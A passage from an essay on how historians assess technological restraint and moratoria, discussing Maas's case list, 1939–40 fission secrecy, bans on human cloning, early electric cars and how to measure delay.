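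Historians undercount restraint because they miss projects that scientists quietly dropped, but they also miss secret breaches, which makes moratoria look more successful than they were. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need proper investigation. A longer list will help identify the conditions for success only if researchers also look for comparable technologies that went ahead.

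Conditions also tend to occur together. A new field is usually small, with little money and no powerful companies, so it is hard to tell which of these made restraint possible. Comparing the same people at different times helps somewhat. The physics of fission hardly changed between 1939 and 1940, and many of the same physicists were involved, but attempts at secrecy failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940. War, the end of French competition and a better review system all arrived within about a year, however, so their effects are still hard to separate.

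The hardest part of comparing these cases is telling restraint apart from inability or lack of demand. Many governments restricted reproductive cloning of people, apparently with success, since Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* finds no good reason to believe that the few fringe figures who claimed to have attempted it succeeded. But the laws may have stopped very few people who would otherwise have tried, because the procedure was difficult and dangerous, and Cook-Deegan could see no compelling reason to clone anyone in 1997.

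The same doubt applies to many of Maas's examples. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but batteries also limited how far an electric car could go. He says that risk and cost together ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, but either alone might have been enough. In his later essay *No True Scotland*, he says he has answered the objection that all such technologies were frivolous, short of resources or obvious dead ends. Showing that some were not is enough to refute the claim that technologies are inevitable, but to count as restraint, each case needs its own evidence that someone wanted the technology, had a workable plan and could have paid for it.

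Delay is just as hard to measure, because it depends on when the work would otherwise have happened. If researchers spend the first eight months of a one-year moratorium building a laboratory they needed anyway, the moratorium delays their work by only four months. Historians, like the judges of a prize for restraint, could look for evidence from before the decision, such as building plans and equipment orders. But they couldn't tell from this evidence whether an unknown rival was about to do the work first.
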